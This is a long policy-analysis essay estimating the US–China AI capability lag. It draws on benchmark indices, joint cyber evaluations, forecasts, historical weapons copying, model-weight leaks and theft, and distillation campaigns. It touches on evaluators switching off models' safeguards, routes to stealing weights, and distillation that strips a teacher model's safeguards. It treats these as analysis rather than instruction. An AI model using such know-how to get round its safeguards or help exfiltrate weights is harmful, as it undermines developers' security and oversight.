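It was also well behind in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested K3 together, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
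|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on 41 browser flaws that could run any code | none | none | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the best open-weight model for cyberattacks. In ExploitBench, the browser test, each model tries to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent overall, against 24 for GLM-5.2, by completing earlier stages of the test, but it never reached the last and most serious stage.

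The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so K3's one success shows only that it can attack small, poorly protected systems. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from them.

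### Turning a score into months

scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two capability indices. On each one, the release dates of the American models just below and just above K3 give a bracket for the backward-looking gap.

| | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| American model just below K3 | Opus 4.8, 28 May | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February |
| American model just above K3 | Fable 5, 9 June | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March |
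| Bracket, in months | 1.22–1.61 | 4.37–5.29 |
| Interpolated lag, in months | 1.48 | 5.27 |
| Lag between fitted trends, in months | 2.89 | 6.08 |

On the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 4.8 came out 49 days (1.61 months) before K3, and Fable 5 came out 37 days (1.22 months) before it.

Interpolation picks a point within the bracket by assuming that American scores rose steadily between the two releases. If *s* is K3's score, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the lower and higher American scores, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the lags measured from those two models, then:

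lag = *t*₁ − (*t*₁ − *t*₂) × (*s* − *s*₁) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

The interpolated lag of 1.48 months is 45 days, four days less than the lag behind Opus 4.8. Since the bracket is 12 days wide, K3's score must have been about a third of the way from Opus 4.8's to Fable 5's. On the Epoch index, K3 scored almost the same as GPT-5.3 Codex, so K3's interpolated lag is close to the upper end of the bracket.

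The last row of the table gives the distance in time between the curves that scaling01 fitted to each country's best models. For example, if the American line rises by 15 points a year and the Chinese line is 7.5 points lower today, the American line was at today's Chinese level six months ago, so the lag is six months. For the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 used an S-shaped curve because no model can score more than 100.

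The trend lag on that index is nearly twice the interpolated lag because K3 scored above the trend of earlier Chinese models. On the Epoch index, K3 was almost exactly on the Chinese trend, as thezvi also noted.

### Why the two indices disagree

A lag of 1.5 months would mean China had nearly caught up, while a lag of 5.3 months is close to what other analysts had found before K3. The indices differ because they weight skills differently. Agentic tasks and short coding tasks, which were K3's strengths, made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. The Epoch score also drew on FrontierMath, chess puzzles and factual recall.

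scaling01's attempt to predict K3's Epoch score supports this explanation. Before Epoch's first results arrived, scaling01 used the relationship between the two indices in earlier models to convert K3's Artificial Analysis score, and got 158.3. The score calculated from K3's actual test results was 155.5. K3 therefore seems to have been better at what Artificial Analysis tests than at other things, although the prediction had an 80 per cent range of 154.5 to 162.0, which includes the lower figure.

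scaling01 argues that the Epoch index is the better measure of general ability, because it estimates the difficulty of each test from the data, and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems right for the question of which country is ahead in research. A company choosing a model to build websites would learn more from the Artificial Analysis index, or from WebDev Arena.

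### How uncertain the lag is

The bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only the gap between two release dates, and the real uncertainty is much larger. K3's Epoch score had a 90 per cent range of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's list of scores from May 2026, the first American model above the bottom of that range is GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the first above the top is GPT-5.5, from 23 April. K3 could therefore have been anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months behind, even if every American score was exactly right.

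The American scores are uncertain too, and a small change in one of them can move the bracket. The May list gives GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9 points, slightly more than K3's 155.5, but scaling01's calculation puts it slightly below K3. With the May figure, GPT-5.3 Codex becomes the model above K3, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which held the previous American record of 154.2, becomes the one below. The bracket then runs from 5.3 to 7.1 months. The interpolated lag changes much less, from 5.3 months to 5.7, which is a good reason to prefer it to either end of the bracket.

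### The forecast for matching Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at cyberattacks that the company gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. Anthropic published the model's score only on its own version of the Epoch index, and scaling01 converted that score to about 161 points on Epoch's scale, with a 90 per cent range of 158 to 166.

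K3 was so far below Mythos Preview that including it makes no difference to the backward-looking gap, which depends only on American models with scores near K3's. It does affect the forward-looking gap. scaling01 extended three Chinese trend lines until they reached 161 points:

| Trend | Date it reaches 161 | Months after 7 April 2026 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's models | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
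| Z.ai's models | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7–14.4 |

These forecasts are slightly inconsistent. China catches up as soon as one of its companies does, so if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, the national trend's forecast of March must be too late. But Moonshot and Z.ai were the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, and the fastest in any group tend to be those that have been lucky recently. An estimate of 8.6 months is therefore probably a little optimistic for China, and 11 months a little pessimistic.

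The ranges also assume that Mythos Preview's score was exactly 161. Moonshot's trend rises by 13.8 points a year, so it would reach 166 about four months later than 161, and 158 two to three months earlier.

### What release dates hide

The forecast counts from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to outside organisations. Anthropic's employees had been able to use a version of the model since 24 February. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has about the same Epoch score (160), on 9 June. Any of these dates could reasonably mark when the United States had this level of capability:

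| Starting date | Moonshot's trend | Best Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, use inside Anthropic | 9.9 months | 12.4 months |
| 7 April, restricted release | 8.6 months | 11.0 months |
| 9 June, general release of Fable 5 | 6.5 months | 8.9 months |

The choice of date changes the gap by almost three and a half months. In a race to build the next generation of AI, the date of internal use matters most, because a developer can use a model for research as soon as its staff have it. Someone worried about when criminals could get the same abilities would count from the restricted release, when defenders got their head start. The public release date is the right one for comparing products.

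The February date is less certain than the others, because the version that employees first used may have differed from the one Anthropic later described. Chinese developers also use their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays should be added to the American lead, not the full 105 days between internal use and the release of Fable 5. scaling01 thought that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about another month, and ChinaTalk allowed two months for unreleased models.

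An open-weight model's lag depends on whether it is counted from the model's announcement or from the release of its weights. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Raschka, who counts from the release of the weights, found K3 95 days behind. Ninety-five days before 27 July is 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Counted from the announcement, the lag would have been 84 days.

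### Early evidence on the forecast

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and within weeks it had come close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cyber test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On this test, a Chinese model caught up within about five months of Mythos Preview's restricted release, much sooner than the 8.6 months that scaling01 had forecast for general ability.

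Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues ran the comparison for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview had "now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted that these abilities would spread, so the claim is worth checking against a broader measure. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cybersecurity-only version of the Epoch index and found GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had probably matched Mythos Preview at one kind of attack but still trailed it in cybersecurity as a whole.

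Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, gives better evidence about general ability. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka gives K3.1 Pro 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps its tests comparable over time. No public closed model had reached that score before Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro must have beaten Fable 5.

By this measure, a Chinese developer took at most 148 days, or 4.9 months, to overtake Fable 5 after its public release. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, the developer also overtook it within 6.9 months of its restricted release and within 8.3 months of Anthropic's staff beginning to use it. scaling01's 90 per cent range for Moonshot began at 7.1 months, so K3.1 Pro arrived slightly earlier than the range predicted.

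That suggests the estimate of 11 months was too long. It does not refute the forecast, which was about the Epoch index. Chinese models have tended to do better on Artificial Analysis's tests, and K3.1 Pro may still have been below 161 on Epoch's scale.

### Unreleased models in November 2026

In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back, partly because it was unclear what the law would allow. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. If scaling01 was right about that model, Anthropic had it for at least six weeks before anyone could compare it with K3, and K3 seemed close to the American frontier in large part because of that delay.

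In November, OpenAI gave outsiders direct evidence by publishing a chart of how well its models predict text before any further training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out a very large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next model, which OpenAI had not released.

The chart shows perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each token, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2.

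Nobody can convert the gap on this chart into months with any confidence. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later training, especially training to reason. The chart therefore shows that OpenAI has a stronger base model, but not how much better the finished product will be. Comparing OpenAI's model with Chinese ones would be harder still, since developers divide text into tokens differently and test their models on different text. thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little suitable test text.

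Anthropic has disclosed less than OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who studies AI timelines, thanked OpenAI for sharing more. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for over three months before releasing anything comparable to the public, but that doesn't show how far ahead its current internal models are.

Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap between Chinese and American models may be widening, even though Z.ai would benefit from people believing the opposite. Public scores can't show whether Tang is right while American companies keep stronger models to themselves.

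### The newest estimates

Several groups have published estimates of the lead since the spring. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes its finding from May that the best open-weight models of 2026 had trailed closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI had earlier found that Chinese models, open or closed, trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

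Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of that gap, which is based on the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models on cybersecurity.

| Estimate | Date | Followers | Skills | Lag in months |
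|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Long tasks, mostly software | 4.4 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3.1 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Raschka's figure is the lowest partly because he matches the follower to the first closed model that equalled or beat it, which always gives the lower end of the bracket. But he also keeps counting after release, which raised K3.1 Pro's lag from 64 days to 93.

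His earlier results also show how much the lag varies from one model to the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. A single release can make the gap appear to close or grow, when the change may only reflect which developer released a model that month.

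The cyber estimates are higher, and AISI's results suggest that one reason is a longer lag on long tasks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, GLM-5.2 was about as good as models released four months earlier. On the long simulated network attack, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident about the second result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked cyber skill or lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably overstates their lag slightly.

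AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so by its own tests the gap had narrowed. Barry used different tests and a different model, so his later estimate of six to seven months does not show that the gap has widened again.

The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the tests. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 tests and found open-weight models four to six months behind on the nine public ones, but eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Raschka's and Mozilla's figures may therefore be too low. In September, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test that few developers are likely to have trained for, in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

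The estimates disagree even more about the future. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. If scaling01's trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the Epoch index. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, so its growth rates deserve some caution.

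Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts instead that the lag will grow to up to nine months, as the United States restricts access to rented chips and American developers make distillation harder. Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had delayed its releases for lack of chips. Such shortages could plausibly lengthen the lag, but the nine-month figure is a projection. The most recent measurement is K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days at release.

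The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. thezvi wrote of K3 that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". scaling01 puts the doubling time for the length of software tasks that models can complete at about four months. At that rate, the models of a developer 5.3 months behind can complete tasks 40 per cent as long as those the leader's models can complete. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, the figure would fall to 16 per cent.

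## Copying aircraft, cyber tools and model weights

Moonshot and DeepSeek were months behind partly because they trained their own models. A developer that obtained a rival's weights could catch up in the time it takes to transfer a file. Countries have long copied each other's weapons, but a country that copied a bomber's design still had to build each aircraft.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

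In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok, in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet air force had only about 32 working four-engined bombers, all outdated, and the United States had refused to supply B-29s, so the Soviet Union kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them exactly and cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev was already developing.

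Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, flew another and kept the third for reference, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. They measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings. Sixty-four design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes worked on the copy, the Tu-4. It first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order, and entered service in 1949. FAS's *Tu-4 BULL* gives a Russian figure of 847 aircraft built by the end of production in 1952. Western analysts thought up to 1,300 were in service by 1954, about 50% more than the Russian figure for total production.

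Soviet factories had the original aircraft but still had to work out how to make it. The B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick, and Soviet mills could not produce sheets of that thickness. Tupolev's engineers used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick, depending on the strength each part needed, and their copy, the Tu-4, weighed only 1 per cent more than a B-29. A Russian museum director recalls in CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'* that the Soviet engines they fitted caught fire at first, as the American ones had. Soviet industry could not make the large tyres, so agents bought them from war-surplus dealers in the West.

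The B-29 first flew in September 1942, so the Soviet Union was 56 months behind when the Tu-4 first flew. Copying spared it much of the trial and error of designing such an aircraft. The American programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). But the Soviet Union still had to equip three large factories, and each additional Tu-4 needed four engines and a full set of other parts.

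The copy also aged quickly, and the Soviet air force began replacing it with jets in 1954. The Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. It could fly 5,400 km with three tonnes of bombs, while Tupolev had planned for his cancelled bomber to fly 6,500 km with four, though nobody tested that design.

The work nevertheless taught Soviet industry to make new materials, electronics and remote-controlled guns. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Tu-4 with bringing the whole aircraft industry up to date. Soviet engineers had to work out how to make nearly every part, which made them much better at building the bombers that followed.

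### Stolen designs and the stealth fighter

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, think advanced weapons have since become much harder to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they write that Germany matched HMS Dreadnought within three to five years, while China had still not matched America's F-22 stealth fighter after twenty.

They attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many precise, interacting parts that fixing one problem often creates another. Only a country with suitable laboratories, machine tools and trained workers can use a stolen design. The Soviet Union, for example, learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

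Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit: people gain it through experience and cannot fully write it down. An engineer may know that one design will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to explain why. Even the country that invented something can lose this knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left.

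The Gillis cite component counts as evidence that combat aircraft have become more complex, with hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. These counts probably use different definitions of a component, since Tupolev's team counted 105,000 parts in a bomber from 1944. Lines of code are clearer evidence of the trend. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000, the F-22 has 1.7 million, and the newer F-35 has 5.6 million.

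China had far more help than Germany did. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and it could buy Russian engines to study. It started work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. The F-22 also took about twenty years, so China saved no time.

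The J-20 was still worse in several ways. Parts of its shape made it easier to detect, and China had spent $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015 without producing a reliable one for it. Nor was the J-20 especially cheap. At an estimated $100 million to $120 million each, against $143 million for an F-22, it cost 16 to 30 per cent less. (The Gillis give 14 to 20 per cent, which does not match their own prices.)

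Their best evidence comes from the United States. In 2017, six years after F-22 production had stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion before paying for any aircraft, even though the United States had designed the F-22.

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, accepts this argument for stealth fighters but doubts that it applies to weapons in general. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he points out that HMS Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, while stealth required new research. A fairer modern comparison would be precision-guided weapons, which China seems to have mastered more easily. He adds that export controls and patents also slow copying, and that the legal arms trade may spread technology more effectively than hacking does.

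The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the general rise in complexity matters more than the difference between new research and new combinations. In a sequel in the same magazine, they noted that stealth had spread slowly even though its principles were public.

Later assessments of Chinese missiles support Farley. TWZ's *A Guide To China's Increasingly Impressive Air-To-Air Missile Inventory* says that observers once dismissed them as knockoffs but now accept that the missiles match and sometimes outperform their rivals. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force, argues that a J-20 inferior to the F-35 may be good enough if its missiles outrange American ones.

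The Gillis make a convincing case about one kind of aircraft that is very hard to master, using evidence that ends in 2019. China could still have been less than twenty years behind in air combat, because a country can put its effort into weapons that are easier to master.

### EternalBlue

The Soviet and Chinese engineers struggled to turn designs into working machines. Copying a finished program avoids this problem because the copy works as well as the original.

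America's National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. Twenty-eight days later, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, began using it to spread, and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts in England's National Health Service. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

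In June the NotPetya attack used EternalBlue along with other methods. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies worldwide, including the shipping firm Maersk, and an American official put the total damage at about $10 billion. The two governments blamed Russia's armed forces. Within eleven weeks of publication, two of America's adversaries had therefore used a tool that an American intelligence agency had paid to develop.

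The NSA still had its copy of EternalBlue, but the tool had lost much of its value. Microsoft had released a security update in March, a month before the tool became public, and WannaCry gave users an urgent reason to install it. EternalBlue then worked only on computers without the update. A leaked AI model loses less of its value, because no software update can stop it from writing code or answering questions.

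### Leaked, published and stolen weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had trained the largest model, with 65 billion weights, for three weeks on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. This took about a million chip-hours, which would cost about $2 million at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for renting its newer chips. At two bytes per weight, the model took up 130 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection could download in about three hours.

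Within days of the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. The leak did not give them a model as capable as the leader's, because OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Meta lost control over who could use LLaMA but could still use it as before, and in July it deliberately published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

Most leading Chinese developers now publish weights too. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. Luong argues that wide use helps Chinese developers improve their models, but does not settle whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because it was short of chips. Most "open" models come without their training data, so publishing weights does not reveal everything about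 a model.

Developers that keep their weights secret have to protect them while using them to serve customers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and exploiting software flaws. It proposed five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states. RAND judged that reaching the highest level would take much more investment over several years. In the meantime, it recommended that developers keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them.

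Some developers have since improved their security. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter measures, including limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These limits help because the files are large. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A thief who could remove only one gigabyte a day without setting off an alarm would need 22 months to steal a model of that size. Anthropic did not claim that its measures would stop the most capable states, and Amodei was still calling for stronger protection in 2026.

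The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind closed ones, so a thief has less to gain from stealing a closed model. But some open-weight models, such as GLM-5.3, are also good at cyberattacks, so a small group using one might now be able to carry out thefts that RAND would have expected only from a better-funded group.

### What non-rivalry does to a count

Economists call a good non-rival if one party's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A bomber is a rival good, because two air forces cannot fly the same one at once. Software is non-rival, and this changes both the cost of further copies and the effect of a theft:

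| Case | What the copier obtained | Time to a working copy | Cost of each further copy | What the copier still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 | Three complete aircraft | 23 months | Four engines and about 105,000 parts | Enough range to bomb the United States and return |
| J-20 | Design files and a wreck | About 20 years | $100–120 million | Engines and software to match the F-22 |
| EternalBlue | A finished program | 28 days at most | Almost nothing | A way into updated computers |
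| LLaMA | Finished weights | Days | A download of up to 130 gigabytes | The chips to train a successor |

If starting production costs *F* and each unit then costs *c*, the average cost of *n* units is:

average cost = *F*/*n* + *c*

Restarting F-22 production would cost $10 billion, and the Gillis' figures imply that 194 more aircraft would then cost about $206 million each. Including the restart, one new F-22 would cost $10.2 billion and 194 would average $258 million, but no order could bring the average below $206 million. The fixed cost of DeepSeek's V3 is at least the $5.6 million the company reported for the final training run, and copying the model file costs almost nothing. At $5.6 million, ten thousand copies would average $560 each, excluding the hardware to run them.

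Counting copies of a model is therefore almost useless for measuring its developer's strength. A count of dreadnoughts reflected industrial effort, but anyone with one copy of V3 can make twenty more. It makes more sense to count different models and separately measure the hardware each side has to run them.

Stealing an AI model also differs from capturing an aircraft because it leaves the victim's stock unchanged. If one country has 100 bombers and a rival with none captures three, the count becomes 97 to three. If the rival copies the country's best AI model, both have it, and the country can lose a qualitative edge overnight, even if it took years to build.

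A government might steal a model without anyone else noticing. Unlike a battleship, a model can be built up and used in secret, and the government would have no reason to submit it to a public leaderboard. Estimates based on released models, such as CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, would not reveal that the gap had closed. If the developer had not yet released the stolen model, the thief could even have a more capable model than any on the market.

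Open publication is easier to see but harder to assign to a country. When Moonshot published K3's weights, American companies with enough hardware could run the model too. K3 therefore counts towards China's ability to build models, but it adds to the capabilities both countries can use. As long as China's best models are open-weight, the United States will have access to models at least as good as China's, even if it falls behind in making them.

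### What a copied model does not provide

A stolen model is of little use without chips. V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server with eight H100s. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, expects compute to limit what China could gain from theft. In its forecast, China steals both weights and research secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028. The group assumes that China concentrates its chips in one national project with 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent.

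This forecast has not been tested. It assumes that China has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced chips, a 2024 estimate that is close to the 14 per cent implied by ChinaTalk's later count. But concentrating two thirds of China's chips in one project would be a drastic change.

Stolen models also age quickly, because the top model on the Epoch index typically keeps first place for only about seven weeks. Suppose a follower whose own models stay 12 months behind steals the leader's newest model:

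| Months after the theft | Lag of the stolen model | Lag of the follower's own best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 12 months | 12 months |

After a year, the stolen model is no better than what the follower can build itself. One theft reduces the average lag over that year from 12 months to six. To stay within three months of the leader, the follower would have to steal a new model every three months, which gives the leader more chances to catch the follower.

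The calculation assumes that the stolen model does not help the follower build better ones. The weights do not include the training data, the code or the results of failed experiments, and downloading them teaches an engineer much less than reproducing 105,000 aircraft parts did. The Gillis' reasoning implies that most of the knowledge needed to build a successor would stay with the people who trained the original.

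This barrier is probably lower in AI than in aircraft. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so any one of them could take only a small part of the knowledge to a rival. The AI Futures Project points out that AI companies constantly hire each other's leading researchers and learn from published papers, and thinks this is why all the big developers are within about a year of each other. A thief could also train another model on the stolen model's outputs, which is called distillation, or use the stolen model to do AI research.

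A stolen model could matter most as a researcher, if AI systems come to do much of the work of AI development. It could then supply as many skilled researchers as the thief's chips could run, but their experiments would need chips too. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, having a thousand times as many top researchers with the same compute makes progress only 25 times as fast. Nobody has tested that figure. If it is roughly right, stolen weights could greatly speed up a follower's research, but a leader running the same model on ten times as many chips would still have the advantage.

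## Learning from a rival's model by distillation

A developer can learn from a rival's model without stealing its weights, by putting questions to the model and training its own model on the answers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, and most others in the political debate call this distillation. The term's original technical meaning was narrower. As Epoch AI points out, a smaller "student" model learned from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to every possible output, and paying customers rarely see those probabilities.

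### How answers carry a skill

Suppose the shop that wanted to sort its letters has no clerks to sort the first 10,000 by hand. It can use a large commercial model to sort them and train its own small model on the results. If the large model also gives a probability of only 60 per cent that a letter is a complaint, the small model can learn that such letters are borderline, which the label "complaint" alone would not show.

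A language model learns from a rival model's answers as it learns from any other text, by predicting each token in turn. Long answers are especially useful. If the solution to a mathematics problem is 17, the model learns very little from the number alone, but it can learn what to try at each step from 5,000 tokens of working.

DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model by training smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's answers. One of them rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a popular mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Epoch AI puts the training text at about 4 billion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, training a 32-billion-weight student on it once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/4,300 of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That excludes the compute used to train the Qwen models DeepSeek started from.

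The alternative to distillation is reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives a model a problem and lets it try until it succeeds. If the model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, it has to write out about 100 attempts to produce one success. In distillation, the student model copies a worked solution after reading it once. American developers have no stronger model to copy, and more than half of their compute now goes to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Distillation also uses the rival's chips to generate the answers, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes, so the follower can use its own chips for something else.

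### Why the student gets only part of the model

Stolen weights contain everything the original can do. A student learns only what appears in the answers to the questions its developer thought to ask, and only as much as it has room for. Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek's experiments, in per cent, show the effect of size:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
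|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student's score was 95 per cent as high as R1's on MATH but only 69 per cent as high on GPQA. The smallest student's GPQA score overstates its ability, because guessing on that four-choice test earns about 25 per cent. The MATH scores alone would give the false impression that DeepSeek had transferred almost all of R1's ability to a much smaller model.

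OpenAI's "mini" models have a similar weakness and are often worse than the full versions at recalling facts. Imitation also seems insufficient to produce the strongest reasoning. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale, so the follower still needs chips and practice problems for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic thinks distillation transfers skills beyond the subjects of the questions put to the teacher model. It reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, in its own experiments, distillation helped a student model towards dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects. The teacher's safeguards did not carry over. This wider transfer of skills is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with almost everything,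 but Anthropic has given no figures for the effect.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has three times accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. It published counts for three companies on 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June it accused Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw, and Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, gives the number. Its threat report of 10 September covered five companies in detail. Most of the figures are minimums:

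| Company | February | June | September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 28 million | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | no count | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | | | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

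Of two totals in circulation, the one of about 45 million adds February's figure of 16.5 million exchanges to June's 28 million and covers four companies, while the one of about 151 million covers Alibaba alone. Anthropic sent its letter in the middle of the period that the 151 million covers, so the June figure is probably an early count of the same campaign, and adding the two would count some exchanges twice. The September figures add up to about 190 million for all five companies, or about 206 million with February's figure, which Anthropic treats as separate.

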